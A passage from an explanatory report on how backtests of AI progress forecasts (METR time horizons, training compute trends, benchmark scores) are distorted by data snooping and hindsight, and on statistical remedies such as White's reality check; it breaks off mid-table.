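White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, defines data snooping as using the same data more than once to draw conclusions or choose a model. He considers it practically unavoidable with time series, because researchers usually have only one history to study.

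### Choosing the series and the models

Analysts tend to backtest benchmarks that are still in use. Benchmarks that models solved within months have series too short to test, and those on which models never improved attract little attention. Dropping both kinds leaves series that grew steadily for years, which are the easiest to extrapolate.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) shows how much the choice of series can matter. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on its own capabilities index, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics index, but none on WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code. The first three concentrate on programming and mathematics, which developers have deliberately targeted. The WeirdML result is weak evidence against a general speed-up because the benchmark has only about a year of data from before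 reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024.

Hindsight can also enter when people build a benchmark. A main author on METR's original paper says that METR mostly makes tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage within one or two years, and that this could cause selection bias. A backtest of METR's data with a 2020 origin therefore measures progress on tasks that METR chose years later.

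The rule for picking models can use the future too. Epoch AI prepared each series in four ways:

- models that beat all earlier ones when they came out;
- the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind;
- the best score so far on each day;
- a daily series that rises in a straight line from one record to the next.

A forecaster in 2022 could not have known to follow those three companies. In the fourth version, a fitting window that ends between two records includes part of the later record. Epoch AI reached the same main conclusions with all four versions, so the choice seems to have done little harm there.

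### Choosing the start date, the break and the curve

The worked series starts with the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which has a time horizon of 3.5 minutes. It could just as defensibly start with the November 2023 version, which narrowly set a new record at 3.6 minutes in METR's January 2026 estimates. But the drift forecast would then extend a much steeper line, and its average error would rise from 0.31 to 0.42 doublings, making it less accurate than the 212-day rule, which has an average error of 0.38.

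A break in a trend gives the analyst another date to choose. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration in its capabilities index to 8 April 2024. The analysis covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, of which 17 set a record. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible break dates, fitted two joined straight lines for each, and kept the date with the smallest sum of squared residuals. The index rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it.

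The two joined lines scored better than a single line by 5.2 points on the AIC and 3.4 on the BIC. Both criteria counted the break date as one ordinary parameter, which probably understates the advantage of searching thousands of dates for the best one. Epoch AI also resampled its data 2,000 times, and the two lines scored better about 90% of the time on the AIC and 80% on the BIC, so the result does not depend on one or two models. Epoch AI would have to run the search on simulated series that grow steadily to learn how often it finds a break where there is none.

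The date of the break is uncertain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. A similar analysis of METR's data put the break in October 2024. A later Epoch AI page divides the index by type of model and gives rates of 14 points a year for the best models since the first reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning ones. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single break is a simplification and that real accelerations may be more gradual.

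A backtest that uses the April 2024 break at a forecast origin soon afterwards gives the forecaster information that nobody had at the time. By 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, the faster pace had added only about 3 points beyond the old trend, while the uncertainty interval for o1-preview's score was 10 points wide. By the release of o1 in December, the gap had grown to about 5 points, and o1's interval was 4 points wide. A forecaster could hardly have noticed the acceleration before the end of 2024, let alone measured it.

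The same problem affects the choice of curve. Epoch AI's 2026 comparison ran rolling-origin tests with an expanding window on eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. On the three measures that sped up, the best curve was a pair of separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The test for METR's time horizons begins with data up to January 2024, eight months before the first reasoning model, so at that origin the line for reasoning models has no points and nobody would have proposed this curve. Refitting at each origin keeps later data out of the coefficients, but the idea of splitting the models still comes from later data.

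### Choosing the variable

Whether a release appears to be on trend can depend on which variable is forecast. On METR's original task set, GPT-4 succeeded 36% of the time on average, GPT-5 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%, according to the data Epoch AI published with its analysis. A drift forecast from GPT-4 through GPT-5 gives 74% for Claude Opus 4.5, close to the measured rate. The same method forecasts a time horizon of 206 minutes, about half a doubling below the measured 289.

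*How to game the METR plot*, an online post from December 2025, argues that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from the curve that METR fits to each model's results. A METR employee replied in the comments that other curves give the same trend because the lengths of METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale while average scores rise at a roughly steady rate.

The time horizon and the average score are both legitimate variables to forecast. The time horizon has a clearer meaning, while an average score depends on the mix of tasks and cannot exceed 100%. A tester who tries both and reports only the one that was easier to forecast is choosing with hindsight.

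### Data vintages

Economists have long had to deal with statistical agencies revising their figures. Dean Croushore and Tom Stark built a data set for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia that stores US economic statistics as they stood at successive dates. A researcher can use each stored version, called a data vintage, to repeat a forecast with the numbers that forecasters had at the time.

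METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows how much AI data can change between vintages. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The table shows the effect on several models' time horizons, in minutes.

| Model | Original estimate | January 2026 estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
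| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks in the original set took people between one and four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 improved. In the new set, METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the length of the rest.

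The trend became steeper because the old models moved down and the recent ones moved up. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. Extended for a year, the older vintage gives 4.6-fold growth and the newer one 6.9-fold.

About a month later, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, described in its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). METR estimates each model's time horizon h and slope β by choosing the values that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Its software had also applied a penalty proportional to β², which made every curve slightly too flat. This made the time horizons of very capable models too long, because these models succeed on most of the tasks and a flatter curve falls to 50% only at a longer task length. It tended to make weak models' horizons too short.

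METR removed the effect of the penalty on 3 March 2026, which cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 14 hours 30 minutes to 11 hours 59 minutes. An analyst who backtested the same method on the same models in February and April could therefore get different errors.

### Auditing the worked series

The worked series has most of these faults. METR published its first time horizons, and the pace behind the 212-day rule, on 19 March 2025. That was about three weeks after the first origin, so nobody could have made the first forecast with any of the rules. Every value is a January 2026 estimate, from before the March correction. The list contains only models now known to have set records, and METR left some models out of its January update because they were far from the frontier when they came out. Placing origins on release dates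 also ignores the delay before METR measures a new model.

The table shows the average absolute error, in doublings, of four rules on different versions of the data. The last column adds GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which set a record on the original task set but is missing from the January 2026 data.

| Rule | January 2026 estimates | Original estimates | Original estimates with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
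| No change | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Doubling every 212 days from the last record | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Drift since GPT-4 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Trend regression on all records | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Number of forecasts | 3 | 3 | 4 |

On the original estimates, the drift forecast's lead over the 212-day rule shrinks from 0.06 to 0.01 doublings. Adding one model moves the drift forecast from first place to third. The errors also fall on different models. For example, the drift forecast for Claude Opus 4.5 was slightly too high on the January 2026 estimates but half a doubling too low on the original ones.

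The no-change forecast ranks last in every column, so the finding that growth continued holds in all of them, but the ranking of the three growth rules changes. Even the last column is not a faithful reconstruction, because the worked series omits Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, which also set records on the original task set.

### How the best of several useless rules looks good

Suppose a tester compares ten rules with a benchmark, and none is really better. Each rule's measured advantage is then due to chance and, when divided by its standard error, roughly follows a standard normal distribution. On average, any one rule's advantage is zero, but the largest of the ten is well above zero.

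Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for the expected maximum of N independent draws:

E[max] ≈ (1 − γ)·Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ·Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N·e)),

where Z⁻¹ converts a probability into a standard normal value, γ ≈ 0.577 is the Euler-Mascheroni constant and e ≈ 2.718. For N = 10:

1. Z⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, and multiplying by 0.423 gives 0.54.
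2. Z⁻¹(0.963) is 1.79, and multiplying by 0.577 gives 1.03.
3. The sum is 1.57, so the best of ten useless rules is expected to lead by 1.57 standard errors.

In the worked series, the drift forecast's average advantage over the 212-day rule has a standard error of 0.09 doublings. With that much noise, the best of ten rules with no real advantage would be expected to lead by about 0.14 doublings, more than twice the drift forecast's actual lead. Ten is a realistic number because the five rules and two possible starting versions of GPT-4 already make about that many combinations.

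Trend lines fitted to the same data are not independent, which reduces the effect. If every pair of measured advantages has correlation ρ, the expected maximum is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.75, it halves to 0.07 doublings, still slightly more than the drift forecast's lead.

Investors rate trading strategies by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a risk-free asset divided by the variability of that excess return. Bailey and colleagues calculate that with five years of data, trying more than 45 independent strategies almost guarantees finding one with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1 in the backtest but an expected ratio of zero afterwards. Investors cannot correct for this because analysts rarely report how many strategies they tried.

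### White's reality check

White's reality check tests whether the best of several candidate models beats a benchmark, accounting for its selection from among them. Like the Diebold-Mariano test, it uses differences in forecast loss.

1. For every candidate tried, calculate the loss differentials against the benchmark and their average.
2. Note the largest average.
3. Draw a new sample of forecast dates at random, with repeats allowed, and use the same dates for every candidate. If forecasts overlap, draw blocks of neighbouring dates.
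4. For each candidate, calculate the average over the new sample and subtract its original average. This simulates a world in which no candidate is better than the benchmark.
5. Note the largest result, and repeat from step 3 many times.
6. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the largest result is at least as large as the one in step 2.

Using the same dates for every candidate preserves the correlations between them, so ten nearly identical trend lines do not count as ten separate attempts.

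The worked series has only three forecasts, which give 27 equally likely samples, few enough to check by hand. The benchmark here is the 212-day rule, and the data are the January 2026 estimates. With the drift forecast as the only candidate, 4 of the 27 samples give a result at least as large as its actual advantage, so the p-value is 15%. Adding the trend regression as a second candidate raises the count to 8 and the p-value to 30%, even though the regression did worse than the benchmark.

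The p-value of 15% is too low. The corrected Diebold-Mariano test gives about 28% for the same one-sided comparison, because it allows for how imprecisely scatter can be estimated from three forecasts. The reality check accounts for the search but does not correct for having so few forecasts.

The increase from 15% to 30% also shows that a tester can make a good candidate look insignificant by including many hopeless ones. In 2005, Peter Hansen proposed a version of the test that reduces the influence of poor candidates. Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf published another version the same year that identifies which candidates beat the benchmark instead of testing only the best, as Hansen and Timmermann explain. Corradi and Swanson (2011) review extensions for models refitted on an expanding window when estimation error does not become negligible, as with a short AI series.

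### The probability of backtest overfitting

A related method, from *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014), estimates the probability that the candidate that does best on the data used for selection ranks below the median on the rest. It splits the results into an even number of blocks. For each possible half of the blocks, it finds the best candidate on that half and ranks it on the other half. The estimate is the share of splits in which that candidate ranks below the median.

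The version of the worked series that includes GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has four forecasts and four rules, enough for a small example. If each forecast is a block, there are six ways to choose two of the four blocks.

- The trend regression wins on three of the six halves and comes third on the other half each time.
- The 212-day rule wins on the remaining three, and then comes second twice and third once.

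The winner is therefore below the median in four of six splits, which gives an estimated probability of 67%. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting a selection if this probability is above 5%.

An estimate from four forecasts is very crude. Three of the rules are also almost equally accurate, so small differences decide their ranks. Bailey and colleagues would normally use 16 blocks and many more than ten candidates. Their method also uses later results to pick a winner and then tests it on earlier ones, so while it can show that a ranking is unstable, a stable ranking would not show that a forecaster could have picked the winner in advance.

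### Searching over the split date

A tester can also choose the first forecast origin after seeing the results. In the worked series, the 212-day rule beats the drift forecast if the test starts at the third origin, 7 August 2025, but loses to it if the test starts at either earlier origin.

Hansen and Timmermann calculated that the false positive rate of standard tests of forecast accuracy can more than triple when the tester chooses the split after seeing the data. A test at the 5% level could then give a false positive more than 15% of the time. The problem is worst when the evaluation period is short, because a few lucky forecasts can dominate the average. Hansen and Timmermann propose a test statistic that remains valid when the researcher has considered several split dates.

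The tests by Inoue and Rossi deal similarly with the length of the fitting window. Trying several lengths and reporting the best is data snooping, but fixing one arbitrary length can miss real forecasting ability. Both solutions need a reasonably long series, so a tester with three origins can only show the result for each.

### What the remedies cannot repair

Archived vintages of the data solve the problem of revised numbers. METR keeps both its original and its newer estimates online, along with raw data and code. Copies are less reliable. For example, Epoch AI's table of METR results links every value to METR's March 2025 post, even for models released eight months after that post, and it lists GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes instead of METR's 173.

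No archive contains time horizons recorded before METR invented the measure. The tester also has to decide which version of the estimates to score a forecast against. METR believes its newer tasks have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so scoring an old forecast against a new estimate mixes a change in the measure with an error in the forecast. Using estimates from the original task set avoids this, but only for models that METR tested on that set.

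Fixing the specification in advance limits the search over alternatives. Epoch AI chose six months as its main lead time before comparing its eight curves. Its four measures, four versions of the data and different ways of averaging errors give 24 rankings of those curves, and treating all five lead times equally would have given 120. But Epoch AI already knew that reasoning models had changed the trend when it included a curve for them. Bailey and colleagues raise the same problem with hold-out tests in finance, where an experienced researcher knows how markets behaved in the hidden period and may use that knowledge unconsciously.

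A tester can also report results for every reasonable specification. A METR researcher did this for Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the choice of curve changed its estimated time horizon by a factor of about 1.5. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the estimate by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success could only improve the model's record, but it reduced the estimate from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper. Most alternatives gave lower values than METR's published figure but generally stayed within its wide interval.

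Such a list of specifications shows how much the answer depends on the analyst's choices. It cannot include specifications nobody thought of, and which ones seem reasonable today depends on what happened after the forecast date. Agreement among the specifications is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they all use the same history.

Publishing forecasts before the outcome is known is the only way to keep hindsight from influencing any of the choices. Bailey and colleagues describe a rare example in finance, in which David Leinweber and his co-author Sisk presented a trading strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results on new data six months later. However, a two-year forecast takes two years to produce one result.

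Forecasters can still benefit from hindsight if they publish many forecasts and later draw attention to the best. The measure may also change before a forecast can be checked, as METR's did twice in early 2026. A published forecast of time horizons therefore needs to state which task set and fitting method will be used to score it, and how it will be scored if METR retires them first.

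## Tests on training compute

Analysts have published growth rates for training compute since 2018, so a tester can treat each rate as a forecast from its publication date and score it against later models. This keeps hindsight out of the growth rate, although the tester still chooses which outcome to score.

### The 3.4-month doubling

The first widely cited growth rate for training compute comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. They estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than tenfold growth a year. Compute rose more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet, an image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues report in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) that this trend was based on only 15 systems.

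Amodei and Hernandez gave no forecast for any specific year. They wrote that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon, and thought it could continue for several more years if companies had enough economic incentive. They also warned that past trends can't show how long growth will last, and expected cost and the physics of chips to limit it eventually. According to Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, OpenAI's chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, drew a stronger conclusion, using the trend to argue that artificial general intelligence might plausibly be near.

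Extending the rate to 2025 therefore tests the trend line at a longer lead time than its authors discussed.

1. AlexNet took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a 300,000-fold increase puts AlphaGo Zero at about 1.4 × 10²³.
2. DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 and xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. The gap is about 93 months, or 27.3 doublings at one every 3.4 months.
3. The forecast for July 2025 is therefore about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.
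4. The largest known run is Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is only 11.8 doublings above AlphaGo Zero.

The forecast was too high by 15.5 doublings, or a factor of about 45,000. OpenAI aimed for estimates within a factor of two to three, and if AlphaGo Zero's true figure was three times higher or lower, the miss would be about 14 or 17 doublings, respectively. The no-change forecast, which assumed that the record would never rise again, was too low by 11.8 doublings, so it was more accurate than extending the trend. Under Farmer and Lafond's formula, one reason to expect a large error here is that the lead time was longer than the five years of data used to estimate the slope.

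Small revisions to the doubling time also matter at this lead time. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes an early version of the OpenAI post that gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Changing it to 3.4 months raises the 2025 forecast by 0.8 doublings.

The "AI and Compute" trend failed quickly. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten times in the three years before. Staying on the trend would have required a run about 100 times the size of the one for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at a cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

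A forecaster in 2018 could have predicted this from information outside the series. OpenAI thought that the largest runs used hardware costing less than $10 million, and that the world's hardware budget was $1 trillion a year. Spending that started at $5 million and grew tenfold a year would reach $1 trillion in a little over five years, although cheaper chips would delay this. Two months after OpenAI's post, Carey (2018) argued that experiments growing at this rate would quickly become unaffordable.

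### A close fit to a short period

OpenAI seems to have measured its own period correctly. When Sevilla and colleagues repeated the analysis for September 2012 to December 2017 with 31 models, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months (95% interval 2.8 to 6.2). Growth among the largest models slowed afterwards. Training compute for the seven large-scale models from September 2015 to December 2017 doubled every 3.0 months (interval 2.1 to 3.5), and a straight line fitted its logarithm with an R² of 0.95. For the next 15 large-scale models, up to February 2022, it doubled every 8.7 months (interval 5.4 to 14.6). The intervals for the two periods do not overlap.

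Sevilla and colleagues considered two explanations. Either a single trend slowed after 2017, or companies began a separate class of very large models in late 2015 and OpenAI's trend line mixed the two classes. They preferred the second, partly because it better fitted developments after 2017.

They separated the classes using hindsight. They first picked out the large-scale models by eye, then chose a threshold that reproduced the selection: 0.76 standard deviations above the average logarithm of compute for models published within two years of the one being classified. That window includes later models, so nobody could have applied the rule on the day a model came out. Lowering the threshold to 0.54 changed the doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months.

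### Scoring each published rate

The table shows forecasts of Grok 4's compute, one from each published rate. Each forecast starts from the largest known run at the time, except the 2022 forecast, which starts from the end of Sevilla and colleagues' line for record-setting models. As before, a positive error means the forecast was too low.

| Published rate | Starting point (FLOP) | Lead time | Forecast (FLOP) | Error in doublings | Error of no change |
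|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.4 months (2018) | 1.4 × 10²³ | 7.7 years | 2 × 10³¹ | −15.5 | 11.8 |
| Doubling every 6 months, all models (2022) | 10²⁴ | 3.4 years | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 | 9.0 |
| Doubling every 10 months, large-scale models (2022) | 10²⁴ | 3.4 years | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.9 | 9.0 |
| Fourfold a year (2024) | 5 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 years | 4.5 × 10²⁶ | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| Fivefold a year (2024) | 5 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 years | 6.5 × 10²⁶ | −0.4 | 3.3 |

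In 2022, a forecaster interested in the largest run would naturally have used the rate for large-scale models. The resulting forecast was too low by a factor of about 30. Even the fast end of the rate's 95% interval, a doubling every 7.7 months, gave a forecast too low by a factor of about 13. Sevilla and colleagues had warned that the apparent slowdown might be noise. The six-month rate did better because it came from all models since 2010, whereas the 2018 forecast extended an unusually fast period and the large-scale forecast extended an unusually slow one.

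The 2024 rates did best. Epoch AI recommended growth of four to five times a year as a baseline, before allowing for bottlenecks or speed-ups, and the outcome fell within that range. But the lead time was short, and another rate from the same analysis gives a forecast 1.8 doublings too high. That rate was the 9.5-fold annual growth in training compute for notable language models since June 2017. Epoch AI had attributed this faster growth to language models catching up with the largest models in other areas.

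The five forecasts are all scored against one outcome, so they are not independent tests. If the estimate for Grok 4 is wrong by a factor of two, every error shifts by one doubling. That could change which of the 2024 rates looks better, but the 2018 trend would still be far off.

Estimates for the wider set of notable models have been more stable. Epoch AI put annual growth in their training compute at 4.4-fold in its 2022 analysis, 4.1-fold in 2024 and 4.4-fold in its *Data on AI Models*, as of September 2025. All three estimates start in 2010 and share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three successful forecasts would be.

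### A backtest from 2020

Nobody seems to have published a rolling-origin test of compute trends. The closest thing is a check in which Epoch AI extrapolated from GPT-3 (3 × 10²³ FLOP) to OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Growth of fourfold or fivefold a year gave forecasts within a factor of two of Epoch AI's estimates for both models. However, Epoch AI had calculated those rates from data up to May 2024, which included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

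Epoch AI then repeated the exercise with growth rates from data before GPT-3's release. Training compute had grown 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. Epoch AI judged the resulting projection much more uncertain but still reasonably consistent with the two later models. The table gives the errors these rates imply, measured in doublings, and adds Grok 4.

| Growth rate | GPT-4, March 2023 | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | Grok 4, July 2025 |
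|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |
| 3.2-fold a year | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 6.9-fold a year | −1.7 | −2.4 | −3.5 |
| Average of the two forecasts, in logarithms | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.7 |

Both rates easily beat the no-change forecast, unlike the 2018 trend, but by 2025 their forecasts were about 50-fold apart. The average did very well only because one rate was too low and the other too high, which a forecaster in 2020 could not have known.

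The test uses a single origin, so the three columns overlap almost completely. The data also come from a 2024 version of the dataset, which includes models and estimates that Epoch AI added after 2020. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-4's training compute extends almost five doublings in each direction, more than any error in the GPT-4 column except the no-change forecast's.

### Testing for a slowdown

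A forecaster in 2020 would have done better knowing that growth in frontier training compute had already slowed. Leaving out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, Epoch AI dates a slowdown to around 2018 and puts growth since then at 4.2-fold a year. But a backtest from 2020 can't use that date, because Epoch AI estimated it from data up to May 2024.

The strength of the evidence for the slowdown depends on the test. Allowing the slope to change once lowered the BIC by about 21 points, and the model with the change scored better than the plain exponential in all 1,000 resamples of the data. Epoch AI also ran a 10-fold cross-validation, where the slope change reduced the average squared error only from 0.53 to 0.51. A model that also allowed a sudden jump had an error of 0.54, slightly worse than the plain exponential.

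Cross-validation mostly tests interpolation, though, and the plain exponential and the curve with a change in slope differ more in a forecast. Over five years, the plain exponential's growth of 5.3-fold a year gives about three times as much compute as growth of 4.2-fold a year. Among all notable models, the curve with a change in slope did better than the plain exponential in only 42% of resamples, so the slowdown may be specific to the frontier.

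In a separate analysis of what drives compute growth, Epoch AI got similar slopes for starting years from 2017 to 2019. The estimated recent rate therefore depends little on which of those years is chosen, but this doesn't test whether the rate will last.

### Forecasts built on compute growth

Some forecasts use compute growth to predict when AI will reach a given level of ability. The best known is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, which estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system and when developers could afford it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews how this model and Tom Davidson's 2023 update have done, using a report card by John Crox based on Epoch AI's figures.

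Both models expected effective compute, which combines physical compute with better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year. Crox's figure was 10.7-fold. Most of the gap came from algorithms, where the forecast was 30% a year and the later estimate was 200%. Without the algorithmic gains, the forecast for physical compute was about 2.8-fold a year, against 3.6-fold in Epoch AI's figures. Over five years, that is a shortfall of roughly two doublings for physical compute and six for algorithms. An accurate forecast of training compute would therefore not have been enough to forecast AI progress accurately. Crox's figures also include projections of companies' plans, so they are not purely observed outcomes.

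In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants in a tournament how much developers would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. Hadshar, writing with the institute, compared forecasts from the tournament with Epoch AI's estimates in 2023 and found that some were already inaccurate, although participants had made them after Cotra's forecasts and for an earlier date. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later scored 38 of the tournament's questions. Individual participants did not beat a no-change forecast or simple trend extrapolation. Those questions also covered climate technology and nuclear weapons, so the result is only weak evidence about compute forecasts in particular.

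Sarma and colleagues call for independent checks of influential compute-based models, including systematic comparisons with outcomes. A future check could test Epoch AI's projection of how many notable models will exceed various compute thresholds up to 2030, which has a conservative and an aggressive scenario. Scoring it will depend on the same counting rules, because Epoch AI says the total number of published models above the lower thresholds could easily be four times its projections.

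### What limits these tests now

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, 14 months after its release. There seem to be no published compute estimates for closed frontier models from 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra. Extrapolating from Grok 4 at Epoch AI's current growth rate of fivefold a year gives about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for September 2026, 2.8 doublings above the known record.

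The no-change forecast matched the published record exactly over those 14 months, but someone has probably trained a larger model without publishing its training compute. If so, the known record is only a lower bound, like a time horizon of "at least 16 hours".

The tester also has to decide whether a forecast is about completed runs or published ones. Cotra's forecasts were about completed runs, and in 2020 she guessed that the largest unpublished run had already used two to eight times as much compute as the run for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program. Scoring her forecasts against published runs could therefore add an error of one to three doublings.

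A new flagship model also does not necessarily use more training compute than the last one. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier. Filling gaps in the data by assuming that each new flagship continued the trend puts the forecast into the data it is tested against, so the backtest makes the trend look more reliable than it was.

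## Tests on benchmark scores

There are many more benchmark scores than compute estimates to backtest on, because scores don't depend on developers disclosing how they trained a model. Researchers have tried to predict a new model's score from its training compute, its scores on other benchmarks, and its release date.

### Predicting scores from compute or from other scores

Owen's 2024 paper *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* related training compute to results on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. According to Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), Owen could predict the total across tasks but not the results on individual ones. The total is easier to predict because sudden jumps on single tasks partly average out. Ho and colleagues cite Owen's finding that forecasts are especially hard before a benchmark reaches the steep part of its S-curve.

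Compute is hard to compare across developers because some get more ability from the same amount. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead uses a model's scores on standard benchmarks. It reduces these scores to three numbers, which account for about 97% of the variation among 77 models, and applies a sigmoid to a weighted sum of the three to predict the model's score on another task.

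Ruan and colleagues fitted these curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and predicted the scores of the other 30. On tasks where ability seems to appear suddenly, the predictions were much more accurate than those based on compute alone. Because the split is by training compute and not by date, a small model from 2024 can help to predict a large one from 2023. In a stricter test, they published their fitted curves in May 2024 and applied them to 20 models they had collected by September, including Llama 3.1 405B. They report that the predictions were accurate for these models too.

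However, the method can predict a new model's score on another task only after someone has run the model on the standard benchmarks. The curves can show that a model with certain scores will probably do well elsewhere, but not when such a model will exist.

Since then, the relationship between compute and scores has changed on some benchmarks. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured this change for open-weight models in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They fitted a sigmoid to the score that only the best 2% of models exceed at a given level of compute, separately for each benchmark. They divided the models into four periods up to March 2025, fitted the curve to one period and tested it on the next.

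On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. But this check can hardly detect a curve that is too high, because a curve set at a score of 100% would have every model on or below it and would also miss the target by only two points. The pinball loss, which penalises a curve for being too high, was 21% lower for the sigmoid than for a single constant per benchmark. A few constants, one for each range of compute, did almost as well as the sigmoid.

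The largest movement was on MATH Lvl 5, a set of hard competition problems, where new models exceeded the curve more often than intended. In a related analysis by model size, the estimated score attainable by a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% over the whole period, including later releases. The sigmoid has no term for time, so it is a no-change forecast at any given level of compute, and it works only when better training methods add little to scores.

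### Six routes to a score

Pimpale and colleagues ran the most direct backtest of score forecasts, using 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which tests open-weight models. They used the same six benchmarks as Zhang and colleagues: IFEval (following instructions), BBH (varied reasoning tasks), MATH Lvl 5, GPQA (graduate-level science), MuSR (multi-step reasoning) and MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge).

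Each forecast starts from a model's release date or from its training compute, adjusted for models trained on unusually large amounts of data for their size. The one-step route fits a sigmoid directly:

score = σ(ax + b),

where x is the date or the logarithm of compute, and a and b come from the data. The two-step route first uses a straight line to predict a measure of general ability, z, and then converts z into a score with a sigmoid:

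z = cx + d, then score = σ(ez + f).

They tried two measures of general ability. One is the first principal component of the benchmark scores, the weighted sum that captures the most variation among models. They left the benchmark being predicted out of this sum and calculated the weights from earlier data only. The other is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers.

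Substituting the first equation into the second gives σ(ecx + ed + f), which is also a sigmoid in x, so the one-step route can produce every curve that the two-step route can. The two-step route may still estimate the parameters better, because its second step uses every model in the fitting data. The one-step sigmoid uses only frontier models, those that no model with an earlier date or less compute had outscored.

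For the backtest, Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by date and split them into four roughly equal groups. They ran a rolling-origin test with an expanding window, forecasting the second, third and fourth groups in turn. The table gives the average root mean squared error on frontier models, on a scale where a perfect score is 1.

| Route | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the score | 0.119 | 0.125 |
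| Through Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through first principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The best of the six routes, from date through the principal component, typically missed by about 8 percentage points. Adding an intermediate step did not always help, since the route from compute through Elo was the worst.

The design makes small differences in this table hard to interpret. The frontier depends on the input, so the compute and date columns are probably based on different models. According to the dates in the published data, each of the three test periods lasted only two to three months. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence about longer periods, but they used the method to forecast almost a year ahead.

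Some of the data also came from after the forecast origins. The leaderboard dates from 2024, although about a quarter of the models came out in 2023. Elo ratings change as users compare new models, but the data contain only one rating per model, apparently from when the researchers assembled the dataset. A model's rating can therefore reflect comparisons with models released after the forecast origin.

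Pimpale and colleagues used the second-best route, from date through Elo, for their published forecasts because release dates and Elo ratings are available for almost all frontier models, while compute figures and complete sets of benchmark scores are not. This is a reasonable choice for a forecaster, and the gap between 0.082 and 0.095 is too small to count against it.

### Adding the missing no-change forecast

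Pimpale and colleagues report no result for a no-change forecast, but the scores and release dates they publish are enough for a rough reconstruction. The table divides their 38 models by date into groups of nine, ten, ten and nine. It shows the best score in the first group and each new record after that, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Best in group 1 | New records in group 2 | New records in group 3 | New records in group 4 |
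|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 59 | 60 | 81 | 87 |
| BBH | 56 | 61 | 65, 70 | 73 |
| MATH Lvl 5 | 7 | none | 25, 38 | none |
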